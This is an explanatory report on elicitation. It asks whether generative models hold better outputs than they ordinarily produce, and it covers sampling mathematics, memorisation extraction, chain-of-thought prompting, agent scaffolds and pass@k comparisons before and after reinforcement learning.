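# Whether generative models hold better outputs than they are made to produce

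## What it means for a model to hold an output it does not produce

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or other content after training on large collections of examples. What they produce depends on both their training and how someone uses them. Rewording a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a hundred requests for a story may yield only one worth keeping. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show an ability or an output, whether by prompting, sampling, selecting among many outputs or light further training. Because it so often works, many users and researchers think that models hold better outputs than they ordinarily produce. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "hold" means, since in the loosest sense every model holds every text.

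### How models turn inputs into outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, a large collection of numbers, to make it better at predicting the next token. To generate text, the model takes the tokens so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. For example, after "The dog barked at the", the token "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

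Lemley and Cooper, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, strictly distinguish a model's weights from its decoding procedure. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and so are the probabilities the model assigns to continuations of any given prompt. Two runs of the same prompt differ because the decoding procedure selected different tokens.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt yields the same text every time (small differences between computers aside). Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the draw. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

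p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also use top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most probable tokens before each draw.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model. It often includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. All of this training changes the model's weights, but changing the prompt or temperature does not.

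Many image generators work by diffusion. Developers train a network to estimate the random noise they have added to pictures. To make a new picture, the program first generates an array of random numbers, the starting noise, from a single number called the seed. The network estimates the noise in the array, the program removes part of it, and these two steps repeat a few dozen times until a picture remains. Another network converts the prompt into numbers that steer each estimate towards pictures that fit the words. With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt and seed always give the same picture, so trying a new seed is like drawing another sample of text from a language model.

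### Why a nonzero probability proves nothing

In the loosest sense of "hold", a model holds any output to which it gives a probability above zero. Softmax applies the exponential function to each score, and, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out, that function never equals zero, so every word, and therefore every string of words, gets some probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) reports that a softmax model gives a little probability even to token sequences that its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would never produce. Top-k sampling sets the probability of most tokens to zero during decoding, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

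A model can give a passage a nonzero probability and still be extremely unlikely to produce it. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If the tokens in a particular 300-token passage have a geometric average probability of 0.05, the passage has a probability of 0.05^300, or about 10^-390. The model "contains" this passage only in the sense that it also contains the same passage with every noun misspelt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) discuss the monkey at a typewriter that will produce Shakespeare if given unlimited time. They argue that what matters is how many tries a model needs to produce a given string, compared with similar text that was not in the training data, rather than whether it can produce the string at all.

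Yet a tiny probability for one string is not evidence against a model holding it either. At an average probability of 0.2 per token, an ordinary 300-token answer had a probability of about 10^-210 before the model generated it. For memorised text, the average can be as high as 0.999 per token, at which a model reproduces 300 tokens exactly about 74 per cent of the time. Lemley and Cooper report an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book.

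Someone who wants a good poem does not need one exact string, though. Any good poem will do. The quantity to ask about is therefore the total probability of all outputs above some level of quality, q:

p = Σ P(y | prompt), summed over every output y whose quality is at least q.

If 10^387 different passages were good enough, and each had a probability of 10^-390, then p would be 0.001, or one output in a thousand. We can't count such passages, but we can estimate p by drawing samples and measuring the share that pass. For a sum or a formal proof, we can decide which samples pass with a checker, a test that settles whether an output is correct. Poems need a judge, a person or another model that rates them, and p then depends on whose taste sets q.

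### Search cost

Search cost is the number of samples, or the amount of other effort, that it takes to obtain an output of a given quality. A latent output is one that a model could produce at some stated cost of search or training but does not produce in ordinary use. If each independent sample succeeds with probability p, then k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

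1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.001, this comes to about 10 per cent for 100 samples, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. Where a checker exists, researchers report this chance as pass@k. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves for the number of samples instead. Reaching a chance c of success takes at least log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) samples, which is close to 3/p for c = 0.95. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) had already based a definition on this reasoning. It replaces a yes-or-no test of whether a model reproduces a training text with a test of whether n queries would produce the text with a given probability.

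The number of samples needed to get a particular output ranges from a few to far more than anyone could draw. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, estimated in *GPT 3* how many machine-written poems one must read to find one worth showing off. The estimate was a few hundred for the smallest GPT-2 model, 50 to 100 for the largest, and about five, perhaps only three, for GPT-3 with a good prompt. These figures are rough, since they depend on one reader's taste and Branwen had fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry but only prompted GPT-3. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a passage with a probability of 10^-21 would take about 3 × 10^21 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

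Failed searches also provide evidence about p, the probability that a single sample succeeds, but less than people tend to assume. If p were above about 3/n, n samples would all fail less than 5 per cent of the time. A thousand failures therefore show, at 95 per cent confidence, that p is below about 0.003. But p could still be 0.002, in which case a thousand samples would all fail 14 per cent of the time and 5,000 would almost certainly include a success.

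The bound also holds only for the prompt and sampler used in the failed runs. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, describes one way a failure can mislead. If greedy decoding gets a prompt wrong, the model will return the same wrong answer every time at temperature zero, even where sampling at temperature 1 and ranking the results would nearly always return the right one, so a thousand such runs amount to a single sample. Branwen describes a case where the system around the model interfered. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected questions that GPT-3 seemed to fail, but they had tested them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

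### Prompts that carry the answer

A prompt can supply an ability as well as reveal one. Any competent assistant will repeat a poem if the prompt contains the poem and asks for it back, but nobody would conclude that the model had held the poem all along. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) raise this problem with defining a training text as memorised if some prompt elicits it. Cooper and colleagues tested this by asking OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 from after its training cutoff. It repeated 70.1 per cent of the old openings exactly, and 70.6 per cent of the new ones.

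Few real prompts are so blatant, and partial cases are common. Branwen found that GPT-3 kept drifting from literary parody into other kinds of text, such as one-line reviews of famous novels, until the prompt included the first two or three sentences of an example. Those sentences indicated what kind of text to continue, but they also supplied some of the style, so part of the credit for the result belongs to the person who wrote them.

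Information can enter a model's input in forms that no reader would recognise. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) leaves the weights of Llama-3.1-8B untouched and trains a single input vector, a list of numbers that takes the place of a token in the prompt. One vector was enough to make the model output a chosen text of up to 1,568 tokens. This also worked for up to 792 tokens of random words, whose order the model could not have learned, so the vector held the text.

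One remedy, used by Schwarzschild and colleagues, is to divide the length of a target text by the length of the shortest prompt that a search program can find to elicit it, both measured in tokens. They call the text memorised if the ratio is above 1. On the Pythia family of open models, none of 100 random strings passed this test, and neither did any sentence from news articles published after training. Almost half of a set of famous quotations passed on one of the smaller models.

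Counting tokens is too generous a test, however. Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the success condition slightly, but they found a 22-token prompt that makes Llama 2 13B assign high probability to a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. Brunson made the remark in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt is mostly gibberish, but it includes several words from the remark. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^99 possible 22-token prompts. A search can find the right one only by using the target, which is information from outside the model, to guide each step.

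An output is better evidence of what a model holds when someone could have written the prompt without knowing the answer. GPT-3 produced a recognisable imitation of Branwen's essays from little more than a title line with the author's name and website. That line contains almost nothing of the essay that follows, so Branwen's style must have come from the weights.

Sometimes the prompter supplies an aim rather than content. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method for drawing judgements from a model without human labels. In one trial, the model had to pick the better of two poems, which the researchers had defined as the one that mentioned the sun. Llama 70B did no better than random guessing. A model of that size can surely find the word "sun" in a poem, but nothing in its weights could reveal that the researchers had chosen this criterion. Selecting among outputs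 also supplies information. A person who picks one output out of 1,000 contributes up to ten bits, equivalent to ten yes-or-no answers, and this information should not be credited to the model.

### Gwern's maxim

The best-known statement on the subject is "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", a heading in Branwen's essay *GPT 3*. Branwen argued that when GPT-3 failed at a task, the prompt might be poor, the examples too few or the sampling settings wrong, so one should ask whether any prompt worked.

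A single example can show that some prompt gets the answer, but no one can try every prompt and setting to show that none does. Lemley and Cooper ran into this problem with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in Llama's training data. They tried prompts of various lengths, but the procedure that had extracted *Harry Potter* produced only plausible prose of the model's own. They note that a failed extraction does not imply that the model has memorised nothing. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares what a simple classifier can read from a model's internal states with what the model outputs when prompted. It finds a gap, but likewise cautions that other prompts or training might close it.

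A success shows that a model holds an output only if neither chance nor the prompt can account for it. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the passages, which looks like recall. But it did the same for 1.84 per cent of passages from after its training cutoff, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent recall.

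More seriously, the maxim, taken alone, makes claims of latent ability impossible to refute. Suppose someone holds that GPT-2 could have written a great novel. However many prompts fail, they can reply that the prompts were bad. Asking whether any prompt works does not help, because some prompt works for almost any output. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that optimised prompts can elicit any output, including text that a model never saw in training. The claim is therefore as true of gibberish as of the novel.

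Branwen's own practice was stricter than the slogan. The essay lists four common causes of failure (a short context, a bad prompt, random sampling, and a way of splitting text into tokens that hides spelling from the model) and rules these out before considering that the model cannot do the task. On a parity task, where the answer is always 0 or 1, Branwen looked at the probabilities directly instead of drawing samples. GPT-3 put the two answers at almost exactly 50:50, however many worked examples the prompt contained. This is decent evidence that GPT-3 lacked the ability, at least when asked that way, and it is stronger evidence than a string of wrong guesses would be.

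The maxim sets no limit on the search for a better output. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the set of outputs that a model can reach with prompts of at most k tokens, and *Taming AI Bots* (2023) suggests limiting the search to something like a prompt engineer's work day. Such limits make a claim testable. For example, the claim that a model has a 95 per cent chance of solving a problem within 1,000 samples of a plain prompt implies that p, the chance of success on each sample, is at least 0.003. A thousand failures would then be strong evidence against the claim, even if other prompts might succeed.

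### Produced, present at a cost, or absent

Given a budget, we can sort a model's possible outputs into three groups. An output is readily produced if an ordinary prompt brings it out within a few samples, as with GPT-3's better poems. It is present with a stated amount of effort and compute if getting it takes, say, 3,000 samples and a checker, a day's work on the prompt, or a short fine-tuning run (provided the training did not itself teach the answer, which has to be measured separately). It is absent for practical purposes if no known method obtains it with an amount of effort and compute that anyone would spend, or if every prompt that obtains it must already contain it.

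Whether an output is merely hard to obtain or practically absent depends on the method used to extract it. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 50-token stretches of *The Da Vinci Code* and computed the probability of the 50 tokens that followed each one. As a baseline, they used a Dan Brown novel published after the training cutoff, in which no comparable passage scored above about 10^-21. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above that baseline, which is good evidence that the weights encode them. But the passages that would almost certainly appear within 100,000 tries cover only 12.3 per cent of the book. More than half of the novel is therefore measurably present in the weights but out of reach by sampling alone. A better search method may recover some of it, since the same group has a decoding method that finds low-probability passages with about as much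 computation as drawing 20 samples.

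## Better prompts and scaffolds for the same model

The most direct evidence that models hold more than they ordinarily produce comes from experiments that change the prompt or the program around a model but leave its weights fixed. If the model then scores higher, further training cannot explain the gain. But the new set-up can also add information, tools or computation, so we cannot infer from the size of the gain how much of it the model already held.

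### Step-by-step prompting

In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues tested PaLM, a large language model from Google, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of especially difficult tasks from a public benchmark. One task, "Web of Lies", gives claims such as "Ana lies. Ben says Ana lies. Cara says Ben tells the truth" and asks whether the last person tells the truth. With the standard prompt, which shows a few solved examples with only their final answers, PaLM scored about 50 per cent at every size, which is what guessing would give. When the examples showed the reasoning before each answer, accuracy rose with model size, from about 45 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Someone who saw only the first results would have concluded that making PaLM bigger did not help with this task.

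"Web of Lies" amounts to a parity problem. Each "lies" flips the answer, so the last person is truthful if the word appears an even number of times. GPT-3 failed Branwen's parity test when it had to answer immediately, and PaLM's results suggest how much having to do so matters.

Writing out steps lets a language model carry out more operations in sequence before it answers. The model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, the number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can carry out one after another in a single pass. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can start from it. Li, Liu and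 colleagues prove that a fixed-depth network that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, if the network's internal vectors grow slightly with the length of the problem.

Under the theorem, suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. So Li and colleagues also trained small networks on problems that seem to require many operations in sequence, such as squaring a number repeatedly. Shallow networks failed when they had to answer directly but succeeded when they wrote out steps. Parity is easier, and even a one-layer network can learn to answer it directly. PaLM therefore probably failed on "Web of Lies" because it had not learned a shortcut, not because of a hard limit in its design.

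The prompt seems to contribute little information. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that the instruction "let's think step by step" alone also raises scores, as do worked examples whose reasoning is wrong. The model performs the extra computation with its own weights.

Some experiments test whether extra computation helps without written reasoning steps, by giving the model meaningless filler text before it answers. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute, but no intermediate results to build on. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, improved from 45 to 51 per cent on fairly easy competition mathematics when text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" preceded its answer. So extra computation alone now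 helps somewhat, at least on mathematics.

Most tasks do not need long chains of operations, and writing out steps helps much less on them. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combines results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, and finds large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with written-out steps unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

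### Measuring a gain in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, apply the improvement, and measure the new score. Then estimate C′, the amount of training computation that a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

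C′ / C,

assuming that developers spend the training computation as efficiently as possible in both cases.

One of their estimates uses PaLM. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting raised the score of the 62-billion-weight version by more than switching to the 540-billion-weight version did. Google trained both versions on 780 billion tokens, so the computation was proportional to the number of weights, and the change of prompt was worth at least a 540/62-fold (about ninefold) increase in training computation. Step-by-step prompting also required the model to generate up to ten times as much text per answer.

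Gains measured in this unit depend heavily on the task and the model. The same prompting method had a gain above 67 on a puzzle about joining letters but did little on several other benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains on more recent models. The unit also doesn't show where a gain comes from. They estimated a gain of more than 20 on some tests of mathematics and factual knowledge for Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The calculator did the arithmetic, although Toolformer had to learn when to call it.

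### When models write the steps unasked

Step-by-step prompting now adds less, largely because models write out steps anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only the final answer and never show any working. The models still answered at length about a third of the time. The researchers therefore compared direct answers they had requested with ones they had forced by writing the opening of the answer themselves and cutting the model off 16 tokens later.

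The choice of baseline made a large difference for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with asking for an answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. Writing out the steps still helped considerably, but asking for them added little. In this report's terms, the model now readily produces an output that was once latent.

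A prompt that helped an older model can make a newer one perform worse. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) finds that worked examples of reasoning, the kind that helped PaLM, significantly lower the scores of models already trained to reason. This is probably because the model has to imitate the examples' style and format while solving the problem.

### Scaffolds and tools

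A scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly. It carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or searching the web, and feeds the results back to the model. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared versions of GPT-4 and several scaffolds on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions with a web browser. With a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 on 30 per cent. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the most promising of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38 per cent, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

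The 5 per cent is weak evidence of what the base model held, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for it and acknowledges that more work would probably have narrowed the gap. The comparison does show that OpenAI's post-training, which changed the weights, achieved more than METR's considerable work on scaffolds for the finished model. Scaffolds could also hurt performance, since two publicly available ones did noticeably worse than METR's simplest.

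In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found larger effects in newer models. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Planner-actor-rater has the same model plan, act and judge the work in turn. Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan, then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, the harder of the two.

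| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

Opus has the largest gap, 28 points, between 56 and 84 per cent. However, a software fault cut short many of the Claude runs, all of which used one of the two planning scaffolds, and the table leaves those runs out. Counting them as failures halves the Opus gap to 14 points. If the fault affected harder questions more often, the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

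The 28 points also mix the effect of planning with the effect of different tools, because ReAct came with a web browser while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, differed by about one point for Opus, eleven for Gemini and over 25 for Haiku. The way a scaffold organises the work can therefore matter a great deal even with the same tools, but the study does not show that it mattered much for Opus.

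Extra computation probably doesn't explain the planning scaffolds' advantage over ReAct. Averaged over the five models at Level 2, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt, while the planning scaffolds made fewer than nine. ReAct also generated more text. However, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning step may have prompted some work that these models would do unprompted in ordinary use.

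For coding agents, scaffolds seem to affect token use more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) kept the model fixed and found that success rates differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. With a poor scaffold, a model may therefore still be able to produce a good output but need far more tokens to find it.

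A scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends testing a model with several scaffolds before drawing conclusions about the model itself.

### What published tests leave out

Readers of published tests can rarely tell how hard the testers tried to get good results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, and obtained usable full text for about a quarter of them. Most of these described their prompting strategy. But only 21.2 per cent of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and only 5.6 per cent of those that tested a model capable of using tools reported whether it had any. 1.18 per cent reported every setting that applied.

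About half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. If a paper reports that "AI" fails at diagnosis but omits that the model had no tools and its reasoning mode was off, a reader may conclude from the failure of one set-up that AI lacks the ability. Unreported settings are not necessarily bad, and the audit cannot show that better elicitation would change any particular result.

### How much remains untapped

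Researchers disagree about how much undiscovered ability current models have. Those who think there is a lot cite GPT-3. People discovered most of its known abilities after its release, and better prompts and scaffolds kept revealing more. Companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one, so today's models probably also have undiscovered abilities. If so, safety rules that apply only once a model reaches a measured level of ability may take effect too late.

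The main counterargument is that reinforcement learning has already produced most of the gains that better prompts and scaffolds could offer. It amounts to an automated search, across huge numbers of tasks, for better ways to use the abilities a model has, whether or not it also adds new ones. A clever prompt should therefore add little on tasks like those in training, given a similar amount of computation per answer. Sceptics also say that current models' failures often seem to come from shallow reasoning that no scaffold would fix.

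METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports the sceptics. It found that Claude Code and Codex, coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, did not give longer time horizons than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR resampled its results to gauge the role of chance, Claude Code beat the plain ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent with GPT-5. The test may be slightly unfair to both products, which the companies designed for work with a person who checks in, but it makes a large untapped gain on such tasks unlikely.

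The usual reply is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempts. Running a small business or navigating unfamiliar websites offers no quick, reliable score, and developers have put less training and scaffold-building into such work than into coding. Agents also make more elementary mistakes in such work, which may mean that elicitation has lagged or, equally, that the work is harder for them. One way to limit the uncertainty is to assume that, with better elicitation, a model could do this work about as well as comparable work it was trained on. That gives a rough upper limit, but someone has to judge which tasks are comparable, and it cannot cover abilities nobody thought to test.

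Coding experiments partly test the reply. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with OpenCode, a full commercial-grade one, on ten models. On a benchmark of software bug fixes, a type of task that developers may well have trained for, OpenCode's advantage was about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model and 2.67 for the strongest. On ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, weaker models gained little or nothing from OpenCode, while the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models gained 8.80 and 7.34 points.

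Hu and colleagues then built their own scaffold from separate parts to see which ones mattered. Tools for reading and editing files raised the strongest Qwen model's score by 4.57 points, although it could already do both from a command line. Helper agents with instructions for this kind of task raised it by 5.91 points, though some of that gain is due to the people who wrote the instructions. The complete scaffold added 7.37 points while increasing the text the model read by only 16 per cent and the text it wrote by 38 per cent. In one case, the model ran 133 experiments on the original program with the minimal scaffold and passed a quarter of the tests, while with the new scaffold it ran 43 and passed two-thirds.

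These results suggest that strong models have some untapped ability on unfamiliar work, worth several points on this benchmark. But ProgramBench scores programs with automatic tests, so developers could train models on similar tasks. When work has no such tests, the lack of a reliable score makes it difficult both to train models on it and to measure their untapped ability.

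## Mathematics and agent tasks: many attempts before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only finds better ways to use the ones it has. They have studied the question most closely in mathematics and programming, where a checker can score every attempt. They give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. If the trained model solves problems that the original never does, the training probably added new abilities. Otherwise, it only revealed solutions that the original could already produce.

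### Estimating pass@k

The comparison uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. One could measure it by drawing k samples and seeing whether any is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Researchers usually draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

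Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those attempts, 56 include only wrong ones, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^k, with k = 3, gives 0.49. This shortcut is too low on average, unlike the first estimate, which is right on average.

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. When k equals n, each problem counts as 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. A single lucky sample can then change a problem's result from 0 to 1, and this happens at the high-k end of the curve, the part that matters most to the dispute.

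### Curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test. For mathematics, it compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion weights to versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The six benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each model had 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24. Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples.

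The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several points on competition problems it had not trained on. The table gives the percentage it solved.

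| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Most of the fall in pass@256 came later, while pass@1 rose by about three more points. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the base model scored 96.2 at k = 256, and models trained with each of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly higher. Whether the base model overtakes the trained models at large k, and by how much, therefore depends on the length of training and the difficulty of the problems.

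The starting models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a subset of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues then measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They used perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a lower value means more probable tokens on average. On two AIME24 problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more probable of the base model's own solutions. This fits the view that training picked out solutions the base model already wrote. But two problems are a small sample, and an average over hundreds of tokens can hide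 one decisive step that the base model would almost never take.

A trained model can still keep a consistent lead over its base model when training brings in methods from outside. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, a method called distillation, and its curve stayed well above its base model's throughout.

### How training makes some solutions common and loses others

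A later experiment supports the view that training mostly reveals what a model can already do. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after training. When they sampled the untrained model 64 times on each problem, it solved 60 per cent of them within 4 samples, 91 per cent within 16, and all 29 within 64. These solutions were hardly hidden, since a single sample was already right 23.5 per cent of the time. The result shows how misleading one greedy answer can be, but it leaves open what happens on problems that the base model almost never solves.

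Part of such a gain may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. In another experiment, Du and colleagues trained a small Qwen model and counted an answer as correct only if it appeared in the required format. Training raised this score from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent. Adding a few fixed directions to the untrained model's internal states, mostly ones associated with layout and step breaks, raised it to 19.2 per cent. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy on this more lenient measure from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so longer training seems to have improved the mathematics as well.

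*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar crossing on the 2026 AIME. With 32 attempts per problem, the base model solved 36.7 per cent of the problems. One of its trained versions solved the same share, and the other two solved 30.0 and 26.7 per cent. The test has only 30 problems, however, so those gaps are two and three problems.

The way the training works helps to explain these results. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, often eight, and each attempt i receives a reward r_i of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training then computes

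A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every r_i equals the average and every A_i is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the hardest problems then provide no signal from the reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will include a success less than 1 per cent of the time.

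Training can also make rare solutions disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes an idealised model of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with one common wrong approach and one rare right one. Training can settle on the wrong approach before any attempt uses the right one. The losses should therefore fall mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, which are the ones where making many attempts reveals that it can succeed.

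*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a different reason for the fall. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the success rate is probably near 1/8, and at exactly 1/8 the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is about 10^-15. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In the paper's run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 15 further passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

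The total number of problems a model can solve may also fall even as it learns to solve new ones. Chen and colleagues found that during ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number of others were no longer solved. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They score a wrong attempt as −1, so even when every attempt fails, training can push the model away from what it tried, which the GRPO formula does not do. The falling curves that Yue and colleagues reported are therefore good evidence that standard training loses solutions, but weaker evidence that it never adds any.

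### Right answers without valid reasoning

A checker for mathematics usually looks only at the final answer, and AIME answers are unusually easy to guess. They are always integers from 0 to 999, as the prompt in *EntroCoT* (2026) even reminds the model. A program that guessed at random would hit a given answer within 1,000 tries with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

Guessing evenly among the possible answers, with 1,024 guesses per problem, would "solve" about 19 of an exam's 30 problems. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, the trained Qwen model solved 19 and the base model solved 23. Real models do not guess evenly. They may repeat one wrong answer hundreds of times, which lowers their chances, or favour numbers of a plausible size, which raises them. Either way, the totals alone cannot show how many problems a model worked out.

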